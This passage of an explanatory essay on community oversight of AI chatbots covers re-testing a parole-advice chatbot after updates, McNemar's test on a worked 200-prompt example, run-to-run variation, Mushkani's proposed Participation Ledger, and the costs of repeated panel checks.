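- somebody changes the instructions the model receives when it runs;
- the community amends its norms, so the panel's verdict rests on an old text;
- the chatbot gets new users whom the panel didn't consider, such as teenagers leaving juvenile detention.

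A change in how the developer runs the model can matter too. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) compares several models with compressed copies that need less memory. One Llama model answered 57.2% of benchmark questions correctly, while a compressed copy answered only 17.7% correctly. The researchers suspect a bug in the software that ran the copy, because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked it in other software. A community that had approved the original would have had no reason to expect this drop, so its approval should also specify how the developer runs the model.

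Advice can also become wrong while the model stays the same. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may do badly on long COVID cases. It recommends that public agencies decide in advance what level of drift will trigger a review, and keep a log of retraining and changes in data. A parole chatbot would have the same problem if a state rewrote its curfew rules. An approval should therefore expire, perhaps after a year, even if the model hasn't changed.

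Somebody also has to monitor the model between tests. Mushkani proposes standing groups of residents who could recommend a pause if they saw signs of drift, misuse or harm. They would also update a public register of the criteria that people agree on and those they still dispute.

Users needn't be left without a chatbot when an approval ends. If the developer has produced a new version, the approved one can usually keep running until the panel has tested its replacement.

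### A re-test on 200 fixed cases

A panel can compare two versions of a model by testing both on the same prompts. Suppose the old version failed on 24 of 200 prompts and the new version fails on 16.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 170 | 6 |
| Old version failed | 14 | 10 |

The new version has fixed 14 cases and broken six, a net gain of eight cases, or four percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce such a gain. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains, the exact version of the test uses only the cases where the two results differ, so the other 180 don't affect the result.

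If neither version were better overall, each of the 20 changed cases would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of six or fewer breaks in 20 is 5.8%. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives

p = 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12

The improvement isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it may still be real. The same proportions in 400 cases, with 28 fixes and 12 breaks, would give a p-value of about 0.02.

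Some of the 20 changes may have nothing to do with the retraining. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged model again, 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. At those rates, about three to six answers would change in 200 cases.

Panel members are also inconsistent. Even one who misjudges 5% of outputs would reverse about 19 of 200 verdicts on a second reading. Several members should therefore judge both the old and new answers again, still without knowing which version wrote each one.

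A panel also has to judge both versions by the same norms. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system had the previous May, but acknowledged that changes to the rules might explain some of the difference. If the parole group has reworded a norm since the first test, its panel should judge the old answers again under the new wording.

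A developer might save time by re-running only the 24 failed prompts, but that test could show only improvement. If each of those prompts produces a breach half the time, an unchanged model would pass about 12 of them the second time. The test would also miss all six new failures.

The panel still has to read those six replies, whatever the p-value. Five might be slightly curt, while the sixth tells a user to call her parole officer and confess. If the community's rule forbids severe breaches, that one reply may be enough to reject the new version. Running the six prompts several times on both versions would show which failures are flukes. Members can also look for a common cause, since training the model to follow one norm better may have made it worse at following another. The Botender software didn't generate test cases that would reveal such conflicts between the bot's tasks, and participants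 in its trial asked for them.

### The Participation Ledger

By the time a model is re-tested, the people who remember why a case matters may have left. In February 2026 Mushkani proposed the Participation Ledger, a machine-readable record that connects what people contributed to what developers changed. In an invented example, residents at a consultation about a waterfront promenade notice that an image generator leaves out continuous paths for wheelchairs.

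1. A facilitator makes an evidence record. It contains the prompt and the residents' objection, along with their role, what they consented to and what they were paid. It can also state that others may use the contribution for testing but not for training.
2. The developers change a shared prompt template and a filter on the output. Their entry links these changes to the objection.
3. They attach a replayable test, made up of fixed prompts and a rubric that participants defined. Anyone with access can run it on later versions.
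4. The first version passes, but a later one fails. A community steward issues a capability voucher, which pauses image generation until the developers repair the fault and the model passes again.
5. The people who contributed the test receive a credit for catching the fault. The organisation decides beforehand what a credit is worth in pay.

The voucher works only within an organisation that has agreed to honour it, so it depends on the same contracts and technical controls as any other veto. The links are also reliable only if people enter them honestly. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint that can expose later tampering, but a developer could omit an awkward complaint. Mushkani suggests letting stewards block a release that lacks the required links. Credits might also tempt people to submit poor tests, and the proposed remedies are caps and quality checks.

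Privacy is a more serious problem for people on parole, because a record that ties someone to a question about a missed curfew could get them into trouble. Mushkani recommends pseudonyms and separate storage for sensitive material, but a pseudonym may not do much to hide someone's identity in a group of six.

Mushkani based the ledger's requirements on the review that had found few recorded links between contributions and changes in four urban AI projects. The projects were LIVS and its related work; EVADIA+, which turns consultation responses into planning indicators; AI-EDI-Space and Street Review, which rate public spaces and streets; and WeDesign+, which lets residents create images together.

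| Project | Recruitment | Roles | Consent and privacy | Pay | Links from contributions to changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVS and related work | Reported | Partial | Partial | Not specified | Partial |
| EVADIA+ | Partial | Partial | Partial | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI-EDI-Space and Street Review | Reported | Partial | Partial | Not specified | Partial |
| WeDesign+ | Reported | Partial | Partial | Reported | Partial |

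Only WeDesign+ reported what it paid. The review used public materials, so the projects may have kept better private records. Mushkani also co-wrote papers on three of the projects, so this wasn't an outside review. The coding was strict, though, and counted ambiguous statements as "not specified".

The ledger has had very little testing. Mushkani wrote a formal schema and checked that sample entries fitted it, which shows that software can store the information. Mushkani also plans to interview procurement staff, community stewards and engineers. The paper reports no live deployment, so it has no example of a voucher pausing anything.

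### What repeated checks cost

Organisers have to keep paying for re-tests after launch. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an OECD article by a researcher who did fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, reports that even highly participatory processes often dissolve after launch. In Malawi, travel, translation and pay for governance meetings cost more than a typical AI development budget. The article recommends treating these as operating costs, because a system that collapses when its governance grant runs out is not a success. It gives no figures, and its author is helping to build such governance arrangements.

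The parole chatbot's checks might be cheaper. Suppose members earn $25 an hour, and three of them each review the old and new answers to 200 prompts in a re-test. At two minutes per answer, the re-test takes 40 hours in total and costs $1,000. A six-hour meeting of all 24 members costs $3,600. Four re-tests and one full meeting a year would cost $7,600, not counting travel and translation. With 10,000 conversations a month, that is about six cents per conversation. With only 100 a month, it is more than $6 per conversation, and a small community might reasonably spend the money on a lawyer instead.

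Repeated checks can catch a fault that one test would miss. If an unannounced update raised the breach rate from 1% to 5%, it would add 400 breaches a month. A quarterly sample of 150 outputs, with the same limit of three breaches, would probably detect the change, but users might have received 1,200 extra breaches by then. Requiring the developer to announce every update before release would therefore protect users better than sampling more often, provided the developer complies.

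If the model stays the same, testers can also combine results from separate samples. Four samples of 150 without a breach would lower the upper limit on the breach rate from about 2% after one sample to about 0.5%.

Members of a standing panel may grow used to how the chatbot responds, or come to rely on the fees and hesitate to recommend withdrawal. It would be cheaper to have six members handle the re-tests, replacing two of them each time, and to call the full panel only when an approval ends. A community that can't afford even this can still put an end date in its agreement with the developer. After that date, the developer would have to pay for a new test or stop offering the chatbot.
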